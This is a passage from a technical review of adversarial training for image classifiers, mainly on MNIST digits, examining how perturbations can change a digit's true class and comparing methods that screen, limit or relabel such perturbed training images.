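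On MNIST, an adversarially trained network could be the wrong choice for computing LPIPS. If training with perturbations of up to 0.3 trains it to do something like round pixels to black or white, a new stroke of intensity 0.3 will hardly affect its activations, and an 8 made by adding such strokes to a 3 will seem close to the original. LPIPS also measures only the size of a change, so a 3 with much thicker strokes may be far from its original even though its class is the same.

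Addepalli and colleagues also trained a network to recognise class-changing perturbations without human labels. The network learned to tell whether an image was paired with its own perturbation or with one from another image. This approach relies on class-changing perturbations following the shapes in their images, but perturbations that only thicken or fade a digit's existing strokes also follow those shapes.

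### Looking for label errors

Methods for cleaning ordinary datasets could also search for wrong inherited labels. Confident learning, for instance, trains several classifiers on different parts of the data, so that each image gets its probabilities from a classifier that hasn't seen its label. For each class j it then calculates a threshold, the average probability of j among the nⱼ images labelled j:

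$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i=j}\hat p_j(x_i)$$

An image labelled 3 becomes a suspected 8 if its probability of being an 8 reaches t₈, the average for images labelled 8, and no other class is a stronger candidate. For example, if a redrawn 3 has a probability of 0.70 of being an 8, the method flags it when t₈ is 0.60 but not when t₈ is 0.90.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but in adversarial training it also depends on the image. Worse, the errors are consistent. If most 8s with grey strokes on the left are labelled 3, the classifiers learn from the rest of the data that such images are 3s, so the wrong labels look correct. Training the classifiers only on unaltered digits avoids this, but they are then subject to the same errors as any second classifier.

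### Asking a vision-language model

A more recent option is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) used one to judge altered photographs and texts. The judge receives the original with its correct answer and decides whether the altered version keeps that answer. It then assesses the output of the model under test. According to human labels, 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures the method reported were real.

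These figures cover only inputs that the judge passed, so they don't show how many harmless inputs it rejected. Judging faint strokes in a 28 by 28 image is also a different problem from judging photographs. Such a judge would suit an audit of a few thousand digits better than a training loop, and having it label each perturbed digit without access to the original would probably be safer.

### How many flags would be right

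Even when a screen has good error rates, most of the images it flags can be false alarms, because perturbations that change a digit's true class may be rare. Suppose 2% of 60,000 perturbed images have changed class, and a screen catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 960 changed images and 2,940 unchanged ones, so about 75% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
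|---|---|---|---|
| Digit changed | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Digit unchanged | 2,940 | 55,860 | 58,800 |
| Total | 3,900 | 56,100 | 60,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flagged images are mislabelled. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them. Discarding them lowers the share of wrong labels from 2% to 0.4%, but also removes 2,940 correctly labelled images, which may be among the most useful for training. Giving each flagged image a different digit as its label would create 2,940 new errors and correct at most 960. If the other rates stayed the same, relabelling could reduce the number of errors only with a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%. People could also check the flagged images. Collecting three answers per image would take 11,700 answers, compared with 180,000 for the whole set.

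The share of correct flags depends strongly on how common changed digits are:

$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

The share of a screen's flags that are right depends on how many digits have changed class, as well as on the share of those it catches and its false-alarm rate. With the same screen, 80% of flags are right if a fifth of the digits have changed, but under 2% are right if one in a thousand has. A screen tested on digits redrawn by an algorithm designed to change their class will therefore look much better than it would in ordinary training.

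### Calibrating a screen on human labels

Researchers should measure a screen's errors on perturbed images from the training run they want to screen before relying on it, because unaltered digits are a poor substitute. SelfOracle's threshold was meant to reject one unaltered digit in 10,000, but it rejected four in five of the readable DeepXplore images.

A random sample contains too few changed digits to be efficient. At a rate of 2%, 300 images would include about six. It is better to run the screen first and then sample flagged and passed images separately:

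1. Save perturbed images from training, and have people label a small set of them, with extra images from among those with high scores. Use this set to choose the threshold, and weight the results to allow for the extra images.
2. Run the screen with that threshold on new images, and draw random samples from those it flagged and those it passed.
3. Have people label both samples without knowing which images the screen flagged.
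4. Multiply the share of changed digits in each sample by the size of the group it came from.

In the example above, suppose people label 300 flagged images and find 74 changed digits, then label 1,000 passed images and find 4. The estimated number of changed digits is

$$3{,}900\times\frac{74}{300}+56{,}100\times\frac{4}{1{,}000}\approx 962+224=1{,}186$$

The screen seems to catch 962 of 1,186 changed digits, or 81%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the misses from only four changed digits in 1,000 passed images. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 0.16% to 1.0%, or roughly 90 to 570 missed digits among the 56,100 passed images. Even if the figure of 962 were exact, the screen might catch from 63% to 92% of changed digits. Labelling more passed images narrows this range. Labelling only the flagged ones, as Duan and colleagues did with reported failures, gives no estimate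 of what the screen misses.

Images without a true class need to be counted separately. Riccio and Tonella, like Maryam and colleagues, discarded images when their two judges disagreed about whether there was a digit. That removes some of the hardest cases and can make a screen look more accurate than it is. The calibration also needs to be repeated as training continues, because PGD produces different perturbations as the classifier improves, so a threshold that worked after the first pass may not work after the tenth.

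## Limiting the attack so that the digit keeps its class

Training can restrict the attack so that the digit keeps its true class and the inherited label stays correct, rather than screening for changed digits afterwards. The ideal budget for an image x would be just below its class-change distance ε*(x). Nobody can compute ε*(x), so the methods below use a measurable substitute, such as the classifier's own mistakes or the distance to other training images.

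### A smaller budget for every image

The simplest restriction is to lower the budget for all images. With ε = 0.1, any new stroke is very faint, so a 3 should nearly always remain a 3. It is less clear how far the budget can rise before digits start to change class. The smallest ℓ∞ budget that Tramèr and colleagues tested with people was 0.3, so an audit with human labellers would have to test a candidate such as 0.2.

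Training with a smaller budget leaves the network less robust to larger changes, including harmless ones. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observed in *MMA Training* that an adversarially trained MNIST network usually loses its robustness very sharply once the attack exceeds the training budget. A network trained with a budget of 0.1 would probably fail against many changes of 0.2 that leave the digit easy to read.

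Training with a larger budget can also make a classifier worse. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and attacked all of them at 0.01. Accuracy on test images fell from 69.8% to 69.1% and then 66.0%, although all three networks classified over 99% of the attacked training images correctly. The paper also gives a toy example with two classes separated by a straight line, each 1.75 from the line. Training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a budget of 4, no line can classify every point correctly under attack, and training finds a badly tilted one.

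### Budgets that follow the classifier's mistakes

A budget shared by all images has to suit the most fragile digit in the dataset, so several methods give each image i its own budget, εᵢ. They adjust εᵢ according to whether an attack succeeds, which here means that the classifier's prediction differs from the inherited label.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, wanted each budget to be as large as possible without reaching images of another class. In every pass through the data, their method tries a budget slightly larger than the last one:

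$$\varepsilon_i'=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i+\gamma & \text{if PGD fails at }\varepsilon_i+\gamma\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it succeeds there but fails at }\varepsilon_i\\ \varepsilon_i-\gamma & \text{if it succeeds at both}\end{cases}$$

The new budget is a weighted average of the old εᵢ and εᵢ′, which keeps it from changing abruptly. Training starts with the same budget for every example, usually for ten passes on CIFAR-10. An untrained network's predictions are random, so the budgets would otherwise shrink immediately.

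On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack fell slightly, from 42.4% to 41.2%. The trade-off was worse on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 network gained 12 percentage points on unaltered images but lost 13 under attack at 16/255, the budget used in the ordinary adversarial training it was compared with. Balaji and colleagues give no MNIST results for the method.

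Cheng and colleagues use a simpler rule. Every budget starts at zero, and PGD attacks the image with a budget of εᵢ + η:

$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min(\varepsilon_i+\eta,\;\varepsilon_{\max}) & \text{if the attack fails}\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

The rule adds almost no computation because the same attack also produces the training image. It never lowers a budget, even if the classifier later misclassifies the image. The method also softens the label as the budget grows, which is a way of correcting labels rather than limiting the attack. Cheng and colleagues report 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. That figure deserves caution because it matches what Bartoldson and colleagues reached four years later under the stronger AutoAttack, and because Cheng and colleagues note that networks trained with softened labels tend to do better against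 PGD than against another standard attack.

An early-stopped or "friendly" attack gives every image the same budget but can stop before using all of it. PGD checks the prediction after each step and stops when the classifier first misclassifies the image, or a fixed number of steps later. The image then lies just beyond the classifier's decision boundary, rather than as far into another class as the budget allows. If the classifier never misclassifies the image, the attack runs all its steps and uses the budget as usual.

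### Max-margin training and its results on MNIST

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, computes the budget directly. For an image that the classifier gets right, the margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it wrong:

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \text{the classifier does not predict } y \text{ for } x+\delta\}$$

An exact search is impractical, so Ding and colleagues run PGD with a starting budget and then move back or forth along the direction it found. Ten rounds of bisection locate the point where the prediction changes, and the network trains on the image at that point. They prove that lowering the loss there increases the margin, the image's distance from the boundary. The next pass uses the new margin as its starting budget. This part of the loss excludes images with a margin above a cap, d_max. Images that the classifier gets wrong stay unperturbed.

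With the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, Ding and colleagues set the cap at 0.45. Ordinary adversarial training at 0.4 lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 96.6%, and at 0.45 it failed. Gradually raising the budget from zero, on the same schedule for every digit, solved both problems. MMA brought no further benefit, and Ding and colleagues suspected this was because the task was easy enough for one schedule to suit every digit. Shaeiri and colleagues also found that a gradual increase makes training at 0.4 possible.

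Separate budgets did help in ℓ2. The table gives the average size, over 1,000 test digits, of the smallest perturbation found that changed the prediction.

| Training in ℓ2 | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Average smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MMA, cap of 2 | 99.3% | 2.15 |
| MMA, cap of 6 | 97.7% | 2.76 |
| Common budget of 4 | 91.8% | 2.53 |

With the larger cap, MMA did better than training with a common budget on both measures. Against attacks of size exactly 3, training with a common budget was more accurate (44.5%, compared with about 40% for MMA), but the original label is not always right at that size.

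MMA did less well in later tests on photographs. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that it did not improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. In the CIFAR-100 figures that Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected in *Robust Alignment*, MMA had 18.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PGD training, though MMA was four points ahead on unaltered images.

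### When the classifier and people disagree

All these rules treat a change in the classifier's prediction as if it were a change in the digit. Suppose people start to read a nearly closed 3 as an 8 at a budget of 0.30, and an attack tries 0.31. Balaji and colleagues' rule would respond as follows.

| The attack produces | The classifier predicts | The rule | The inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|
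| A speckled 3 | 5 | Holds or lowers the budget | Right |
| A speckled 3 | 3 | Raises the budget | Right |
| A readable 8 | 8 | Holds or lowers the budget | Wrong |
| A readable 8 | 3 | Raises the budget | Wrong |

In the first row, the rule restricts a perturbation that training needs, but it does no harm to the label. In the last row, the classifier misses a real change of digit, and the rule allows a larger perturbation because the classifier still answers 3. The next attack can produce a clearer 8, still labeled 3. Training on that label makes the classifier more likely to answer 3 again, so the budget can keep growing until it reaches the cap.

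The cap therefore matters more than the rule on MNIST. Ding and colleagues' cap of 0.45 is above the budget of 0.4 at which a person with an image editor changed 88% of digits. On CIFAR-10 they deliberately chose a cap of 32/255, far beyond what any network could withstand. Their network still classified 84.4% of unaltered images correctly, because most margins stayed well below the cap. On MNIST, however, Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network to keep the original label on about 90% of test digits under attack at 0.4, so margins there can grow past the point where people see another digit.

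Some evidence suggests that the classifier's boundary follows human judgement on photographs. Balaji and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images with small budgets often looked ambiguous and visibly changed class at 16/255, while images with large budgets did not. But they relied on their own impression and didn't ask independent labellers.

MMA would have a problem even if the classifier agreed perfectly with people, because it trains on images exactly at the boundary. People would disagree about which digit such an image shows, but its inherited label would still give the original digit a probability of 1.

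### Staying closer to the original than to any other digit

The distances between training images offer a limit that doesn't depend on the classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, let the attack go anywhere as long as the perturbed image x̂ stays at least as close to its original x as to any other image z in the training set X:

$$\|x-\hat x\|\;\le\;\|z-\hat x\|\qquad\text{for every } z\in X\setminus\{x\}$$

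The points that satisfy this condition form the Voronoi cell of x. Cells of different images meet only at their boundaries, so attacks on two originals with different labels can't produce the same image, except on a boundary. This limit also doesn't require choosing an ε. It allows only small perturbations where another class is near and larger ones elsewhere.

The main aim was to let the attack search more of the space, not to protect labels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that balls of a fixed radius around the training images cover only a tiny part of the region where a classifier should be robust. They prove that in some settings a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose decisions follow the Voronoi cells, needs exponentially fewer training images than a method that guarantees correct answers only inside such balls.

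In ℓ2 the cells are convex, and an attack that leaves one can return to the nearest allowed point. In other norms they may not be, so the researchers use a check in place of the usual projection:

1. Find the 10 nearest images to x in each other class, which makes 90 images on MNIST. Images of the same digit don't count, because moving towards another 3 can't make the label 3 wrong.
2. Take a gradient step from the current perturbed image.
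3. Compare the new image's distance to x with its distance to each of the 90.
4. If any of the 90 is closer than x, discard the step and stop. Otherwise continue.

Checking only 90 images is a shortcut, since an unchecked image could in principle be closer.

On MNIST, this network was about as accurate as the one from Mądry and colleagues under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.3. At 0.4 it kept 76.3% accuracy, while the older network fell to 2.6%. The older network was trained only for 0.3, so ordinary training at 0.4 is a fairer comparison. Averaged over all attack sizes tested, accuracy was 81% with Voronoi constraints, 76% after 150 passes of ordinary training at 0.4, and 67% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. So more than half of the improvement in average accuracy came from training on larger perturbations.

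These tests also used attacks that were weak by later standards, the single-step attack and its basic iterative version. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell called their model the most robust MNIST model they knew of, but a year later Shaeiri and colleagues did better at 0.4 against a stronger attack, using only a gradually increasing common budget.

### Adding a norm limit

A Voronoi cell can be very large. In ℓ∞ it includes the uniform grey square. Every MNIST image has fully black background pixels, so each is exactly 0.5 from the square, which therefore satisfies the inequality for every digit.

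Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, combined the cell with an ordinary budget:

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\|\hat x-x\|<\|\hat x-z\|\;\text{ for every } z\in X\setminus\{x\}$$

The strict inequality excludes the shared edges, and the budget keeps the attack from moving far from an image that has no close neighbours. Kim and colleagues designed this adversary to measure robustness rather than to train networks, but the same limit can also be applied to attacks used in training.

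A dataset of two images shows the difference. The images are a 4 and a 9 that are identical except in one pixel, which is 0.10 in the 4 and 0.84 in the 9. The midpoint is 0.47. An attack on the 4 raises the pixel in steps of 0.10.

| Proposed value | Distance to the 4 | Distance to the 9 | Common budget of 0.4 | Voronoi limit | Voronoi limit with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
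| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.50 | stops at 0.40 | 0.35 |

The last three columns give the pixel's value after each step. The common budget moves the image past the midpoint, so it is closer to the 9 but still labeled 4. Under the Voronoi limit, the attack on the 4 stops at 0.40 and the attack on the 9 at 0.54.

Kim and colleagues point out that the combined limit is the same as an ordinary budget when ε is below half the smallest distance between any two images. Their definition also counts images of the same class, so two nearly identical 1s would needlessly limit each other's perturbations. For training, it makes more sense to count only images of other classes, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell do.

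With that change, the Voronoi limit has no effect on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, because 0.3 is less than half the class separation. Any wrong label that ordinary training produces at 0.3 can therefore also occur under the Voronoi limit. At 0.4, the limit affects only images that are within 0.8 of an image from another class, and there are probably few of these.

### A digit can change before it nears a stored image

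The Voronoi limit stops an attack from reaching digits in the dataset, but people also recognise digits that aren't in it. Suppose the training set contains a 3 with white strokes and an 8 that is identical except for two extra white strokes closing the gaps. With a budget of 0.4, an attack can turn the 3 into an 8 by drawing the closing strokes in grey, at 0.4. The result is 0.4 from the 3 but 0.6 from the stored 8, whose closing strokes are at 1, so the Voronoi limit allows it.

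The attack could go further and set both the gaps and the old strokes to 0.5. The image would then be an evenly drawn grey 8, exactly 0.5 from both originals, and the Voronoi limit would still allow the label 3. This example favours the method, because a real training set is unlikely to contain an 8 so close to the 3, and the limit is looser when the nearest 8 is further away.

A similar failure occurs with photographs. Balaji and colleagues show images of a deer that lie within the 8/255 budget of a CIFAR-10 training image of a bird. The deer images are not in the training set, so searching it for nearby images would not have found them.

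Adding grey copies of the stored digits to the comparison set would help in the constructed example. With a copy of the same 8 whose strokes are at 0.5, the attack would have to stop once the gaps reached 0.25, because the perturbed image would then be equally far from the white 3 and the grey 8. The attack could still fade the 3 to 0.5 with its gaps left black, which is a harmless change. But the copy works only when the strokes of the two digits line up. With real digits, the program would first have to align each 8 with each 3, which is the slow step in the search by Tramèr and colleagues.

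### Robust Alignment and images near the boundary

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced another method based on the classifier's own boundary, with two attack budgets. They call an image a boundary sample if the classifier classifies it correctly but a weak attack, with a tenth of the usual budget, can change the prediction. Training uses the weak perturbation for these images and the full budget for the other correctly classified ones.

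The idea came from an experiment on CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation limit is 8/255. Reducing the limit for boundary samples to 0.8/255, or even to zero, hardly affected the network's robustness, and the 0.8/255 limit improved accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the limit for the other images made the network much less robust. If the same held for digits, training could avoid large perturbations of fragile digits with little loss of robustness.

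Within the budget, Wang and colleagues also want the network's internal activations to change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. To encourage this, they make two augmented copies of an image, for instance by cropping and mirroring, and attack both. The network's prediction for a blend of the two attacked copies should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

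With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the full method slightly raised both accuracy on unaltered images, from 82.9% to 83.7%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, from 46.7% to 47.9%. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not on digits.

The method would probably protect few labels if it were applied to MNIST unchanged. With a budget of 0.3, the weak attack could change each pixel by at most 0.03. A 3 that people read as an 8 after a perturbation of 0.25 would count as a boundary sample only if the classifier failed at 0.03. A robust classifier rarely fails at 0.03, so the 3 would usually get the full budget of 0.3. The method would also have to drop mirroring, because a mirrored 3 is not an ordinary 3.

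### Cost, information and guarantees

The methods differ more in the information they use to limit the attack than in the compute they need. The table compares each method with ordinary PGD training, which needs one full attack per image.

| Method | Extra cost | What sets the limit | What it guarantees about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller common budget | None in training; an audit to choose ε | A fixed number | Never another digit if ε is below ε*(x) for every image |
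| Instance-adaptive training | One or two trial attacks per image | The classifier's mistakes | Nothing about what people see |
| MMA | Ten bisection steps after PGD | The classifier's boundary, up to a cap | Nothing beyond what the cap gives |
| Customised training (Cheng and colleagues) | Almost none | The classifier's mistakes, up to a cap | Nothing beyond what the cap gives |
| Early-stopped attack | None; often fewer steps | The classifier's mistakes, within a common budget | Nothing beyond what the budget gives |
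| Voronoi constraints | A neighbour search, then 90 comparisons per step | Distances to labelled images | The original is at least as close as any image checked |
| Voronoi limit with ε | The same, or less | Those distances and a fixed number | The same, and never another digit if ε is below ε*(x) |
| Robust Alignment | A weak attack, and attacks on two augmented copies | The classifier's mistakes at a tenth of the budget | Nothing beyond what the budget gives |

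The original images never change, so a program can store the results of the neighbour search to save computation. A norm limit reduces the work further. At ε = 0.4, only images within 0.8 of the original can be closer to the perturbed image than the original is.

Only the fixed cap is directly linked to what people see, and only if someone has tested it with people. A sensible design would therefore set the cap from a human audit and use a per-image rule only to lower it for particular images. This would keep the number of wrong labels within the level accepted in the audit, but training would still leave out harmless perturbations larger than the cap.

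## Correcting the labels of perturbed digits

Researchers can run the attack with its full perturbation budget and correct the label afterwards, instead of limiting the attack. They can then use an image that has become an 8 as a training example of an 8. If people disagree about which digit an image shows, researchers can give it a soft label, which assigns a probability to each digit.

### Four labels for one ambiguous digit

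Suppose ten people look at a perturbed 3, and four see a 3 while six see an 8. By the 70% standard the image has no true class. With a label that gives each digit j a weight $q_j$, the usual loss becomes

$$L=-\sum_j q_j\log p_j$$

The table gives this loss for two classifiers. Classifier A assigns a probability of 0.91 to 3, the original digit, and 0.01 to each other digit. Classifier B assigns 0.40 to 3, 0.52 to 8 and 0.01 to each of the rest.

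| Label | Weight on 3 | Weight on 8 | Weight on each other digit | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (inherited) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Smoothed | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Most common human answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.65 |
| Human frequency | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.80 | 0.76 |

B is much closer to what people see, but it has the higher loss under both the inherited and the smoothed label. Smoothing makes the classifier less confident without indicating which other digit is plausible, so an 8 gets no more weight than a 7. Training moves each score in proportion to $q_j-p_j$. The smoothed label therefore lowers B's score for 8 by 0.51, almost as much as the hard label (0.52), while the human-frequency label raises it by 0.08.

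The most common human answer is a good label for B, but its loss keeps falling until the classifier is certain of an 8, even though four in ten people see a 3. The human-frequency label has its lowest loss, 0.67, when the classifier assigns probability 0.40 to 3 and 0.60 to 8. With ten labellers, however, the observed share typically differs from the true share by about 15 percentage points.

### Human labels for 500 altered digits

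Rauter and colleagues compared inherited and human labels on MNIST in 2023. They trained two networks using Mądry and colleagues' design, one normally and one with PGD at 0.3. They then retrained each on 500 digits made with Tramèr and colleagues' search algorithm. One version of the retraining used inherited labels, and the other used the most common answer from ten labellers.

They tested the networks on three sets: the 10,000 unaltered test digits, 100 digits perturbed with PGD at 0.3, and 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. On the hand-altered digits, an answer counted as correct if it matched the human label.

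| Starting network | Further training | Unaltered | PGD | Hand-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | None | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Normal | 500 digits, inherited labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| PGD | 500 digits, inherited labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Normal | 500 digits, human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 500 digits, human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
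| Normal | PGD images and the 500 digits together, human labels for the 500 | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining with human labels gave better results in nearly every comparison, and the images were the same, so the labels are the likely cause. But correct labels alone did not produce a good classifier. The normally trained network's predictions matched human labels slightly less often after retraining. The PGD-trained network gained 9 points on the hand-altered digits. It lost 37 points under PGD, probably because the retraining included no PGD images. Rauter and colleagues advise against retraining this way.

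Training on both kinds of image at once worked better. Each step used 1,000 new PGD images and the same 500 altered digits. The resulting network was not the best on either test, but it was reasonably good on both. To compare the networks, Rauter and colleagues supposed that a share ψ of all attacks changes the digit and the rest are PGD:

$$\text{combined accuracy}=\psi\,(\text{accuracy on altered digits})+(1-\psi)\,(\text{accuracy under PGD})$$

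In percent, this gives 79.0 − 8.0ψ for the jointly trained network, 88.9 − 31.0ψ for the PGD-trained one and 80.0ψ for the normal one. Joint training is therefore best when between 43% and 90% of attacks change the digit's true class. Its results fluctuated a good deal during training. After 923 steps the network reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the altered digits, but choosing that checkpoint by its test results would overestimate how well the method works.

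The study does not show how much the human labels contributed to joint training, because it has no joint run in which the 500 digits kept their inherited labels. The experiment corrected only the labels of the deliberately redrawn digits. The PGD images kept their inherited labels throughout, so any wrong labels that PGD produced remained in the training data.

The test sets also had only 100 digits each, so the 95% Wilson interval for a score of 71% runs from about 61% to 79%. Several of the scores on these sets aren't whole percentages, so they can't come from a single test on 100 digits. They may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't explain them.

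### What the "algorithm-defined" labels were

Rauter and colleagues call the uncorrected labels "algorithm-defined", which they explain as "the label of the starting input". By that definition, these are inherited labels. In the abstract, however, they criticize the algorithm for failing to determine the labels correctly, which is odd if the labels were only copied. The search by Tramèr and colleagues also has a target digit for each image, and a reader could just as easily call that target the algorithm's label.

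The difference matters for the score of 7.9%. Random guessing would get about 10%, and a network that gave the same answer for every test image would get at least 8.9%, the share of the rarest digit, 5. A score below both suggests that the network systematically learned wrong answers, which would require most of the 500 labels to be wrong.

Inherited labels should have been right too often to explain the collapse well. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm changed the true class of at most 37% of digits in ℓ∞ and 55% in ℓ0. Rauter and colleagues don't state the norm or budget for their 500 digits, but at similar rates the inherited label would have been right for at least 45% of them. Labels taken from the target digit would have been wrong for most images in ℓ∞, which fits the collapse better.

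The PGD-trained network fits the stated definition better. After retraining, it still classified 92.0% of unaltered digits correctly, but its agreement with people on the altered digits fell from 57.9% to 28.0%. We would expect this from a network that has learned to keep predicting the original digit after someone redraws it. The normal network's collapse might then have another cause, such as the 500 digits having included only successful alterations. Unstable training is a less likely explanation, because the same procedure with human labels gave 95.0%.

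The drop to 7.9% is therefore poor evidence of how much inherited labels harm ordinary adversarial training, where most perturbed digits probably keep their class. The PGD-trained network is more informative because it started from the kind of training that creates inherited labels.

### Soft labels from a teacher network

Dong and colleagues had another network label the perturbed images. Their method, from 2021, is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the predictions of another:

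1. Train a network adversarially with inherited labels. This network is the teacher.
2. Train a second network, and attack each training image as usual.
3. Give the perturbed image to the teacher and divide its ten scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities.
4. Mix these probabilities with the inherited label, and train the second network on the mixture.

With z for the teacher's scores and $e_y$ for the hard label, which gives all its weight to the original digit y, the new label is

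$$q=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\lambda)\,e_y$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the teacher's probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The interpolation weight λ is the weight on the teacher's probabilities, and the original label gets the remaining 1 − λ. Suppose the teacher's scores for a perturbed 3 are 6 for a 3, 5 for an 8 and 0 for every other digit. At T = 1, these scores give probabilities of 0.72 for 3 and 0.27 for 8. On CIFAR-10, the method selected T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. With these values, the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.61 and 0.31, and mixing in the original label then changes them to 0.69 and 0.25.

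Dong and colleagues choose one T and one λ for the whole dataset. They perturb held-out validation images and select the pair of values whose probabilities give the lowest average loss on the labels. If the mixture included a validation image's own label, λ = 0 would always be selected because its loss would be zero. For this selection, they therefore replace $e_y$ with the predictions of a network that has overfitted to the inherited labels of the training set.

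A single temperature and λ can't suit every image perfectly. To check that the compromise is reasonable, they blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes in known proportions, which gave them the correct soft labels. For individual images, the best temperature was mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best λ between 0.5 and 0.7. They acknowledge that their adjustment improves the labels over the whole training set but not image by image.

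The results below are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They show accuracy under AutoAttack at its best point during training and at the end of training.

| Labels | T | λ | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | – | – | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Soft, fixed values | 2 | 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Soft, values chosen by validation loss | 1.47 | 0.8 | 49.05% | 48.80% |

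Robust overfitting, the loss of test robustness late in training, almost disappears. The improvement is 7.4 points at the end of training but only 1.7 at the best checkpoint, so a researcher who already stops early gains much less. The method also requires a complete adversarial training run for the teacher before the main run.

### When the teacher misses the change

The method depends on the teacher's scores reflecting the change of digit. Suppose people read a redrawn 3 as an 8, but the teacher gives class 3 a score of 8, class 8 a score of 2, and every other class a score of 0. With the same T and λ, the new label assigns 0.96 to class 3 and 0.01 to class 8, so it is almost identical to the inherited label and equally wrong.

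Neither adjustment can fix this. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which digit scores highest, and mixing in the inherited label only adds weight to the original digit. Dong and colleagues prove that interpolation can bring the label closer to the true distribution when the teacher is wrong, but their proof assumes that the inherited label is the most likely true class, so it doesn't cover a 3 that most people now read as an 8.

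The validation step could make the problem worse on MNIST. The perturbed validation images also appear to keep their original labels, so the loss measures how well the soft labels predict the original digit. If some of the validation 3s have become 8s, choosing T and λ by this loss favours soft labels that still predict 3 for those images. This may matter little at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but it could matter a great deal at 0.4 on MNIST.

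A PGD-trained teacher is likely to miss many changes of class. The one that Rauter and colleagues trained agreed with people on only 57.9% of the hand-altered digits. Its agreement was probably even lower on digits whose class had changed, because the 100 digits seem to include those that the editor had failed to change, for which the original label is still correct.

A normally trained teacher agreed with people more often, 80.0% of the time, but was wrong on every PGD image, so it would replace many correct labels with wrong ones. The jointly trained network in the same study agreed with people 71.0% of the time and classified 79.0% of PGD images correctly, so it might be a better teacher than either. It would still need human labels for a few hundred altered digits, and Rauter and colleagues didn't test it as a teacher.

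### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no separate teacher. They wanted a network to resist large perturbations that leave the class unchanged but to respond, at least in part, to those that don't. They call it oracle-aligned training, after the oracle that represents human judgement. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a quarter of the final budget, which is 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Keep it there for the first quarter of training, and then raise it steadily.
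2. Until the budget reaches three quarters of its final value, train the network on the unaltered images with their labels, and add a penalty when its prediction changes under attack. At these sizes the method assumes that the class stays the same.
3. After that, alternate between a training step for class-changing perturbations and one for class-preserving perturbations.
4. In the class-changing step, run PGD with a reference budget at least as large as the final one. Then cut the perturbation back to the current budget, and train on the smaller version with a mixed label.
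5. In the class-preserving step, make the attack raise the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. Train the network to predict the same as it does for the unaltered image.

With f for the network's predicted probabilities and $\hat\delta$ for the larger perturbation, the mixed label is

$$q=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)$$

The paper's main text says that α rises during training, but the supplement says it falls from 1 to 0.8. A fall makes more sense, because the original class should count for less as the perturbations grow.

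For example, the network might give an original 3 a probability of 0.98 of being a 3 and 0.01 of being an 8, and give the larger perturbation 0.15 and 0.80. With α = 0.8, the mixed label for the smaller perturbation is then 0.81 for 3 and 0.17 for 8. This would be a good label if one person in six read the image as an 8, but a poor one if most people did. No prediction for the larger perturbation could raise the weight on 8 much above 0.2, so the method softens the labels of partly changed images but can't give a new class to a fully changed one.

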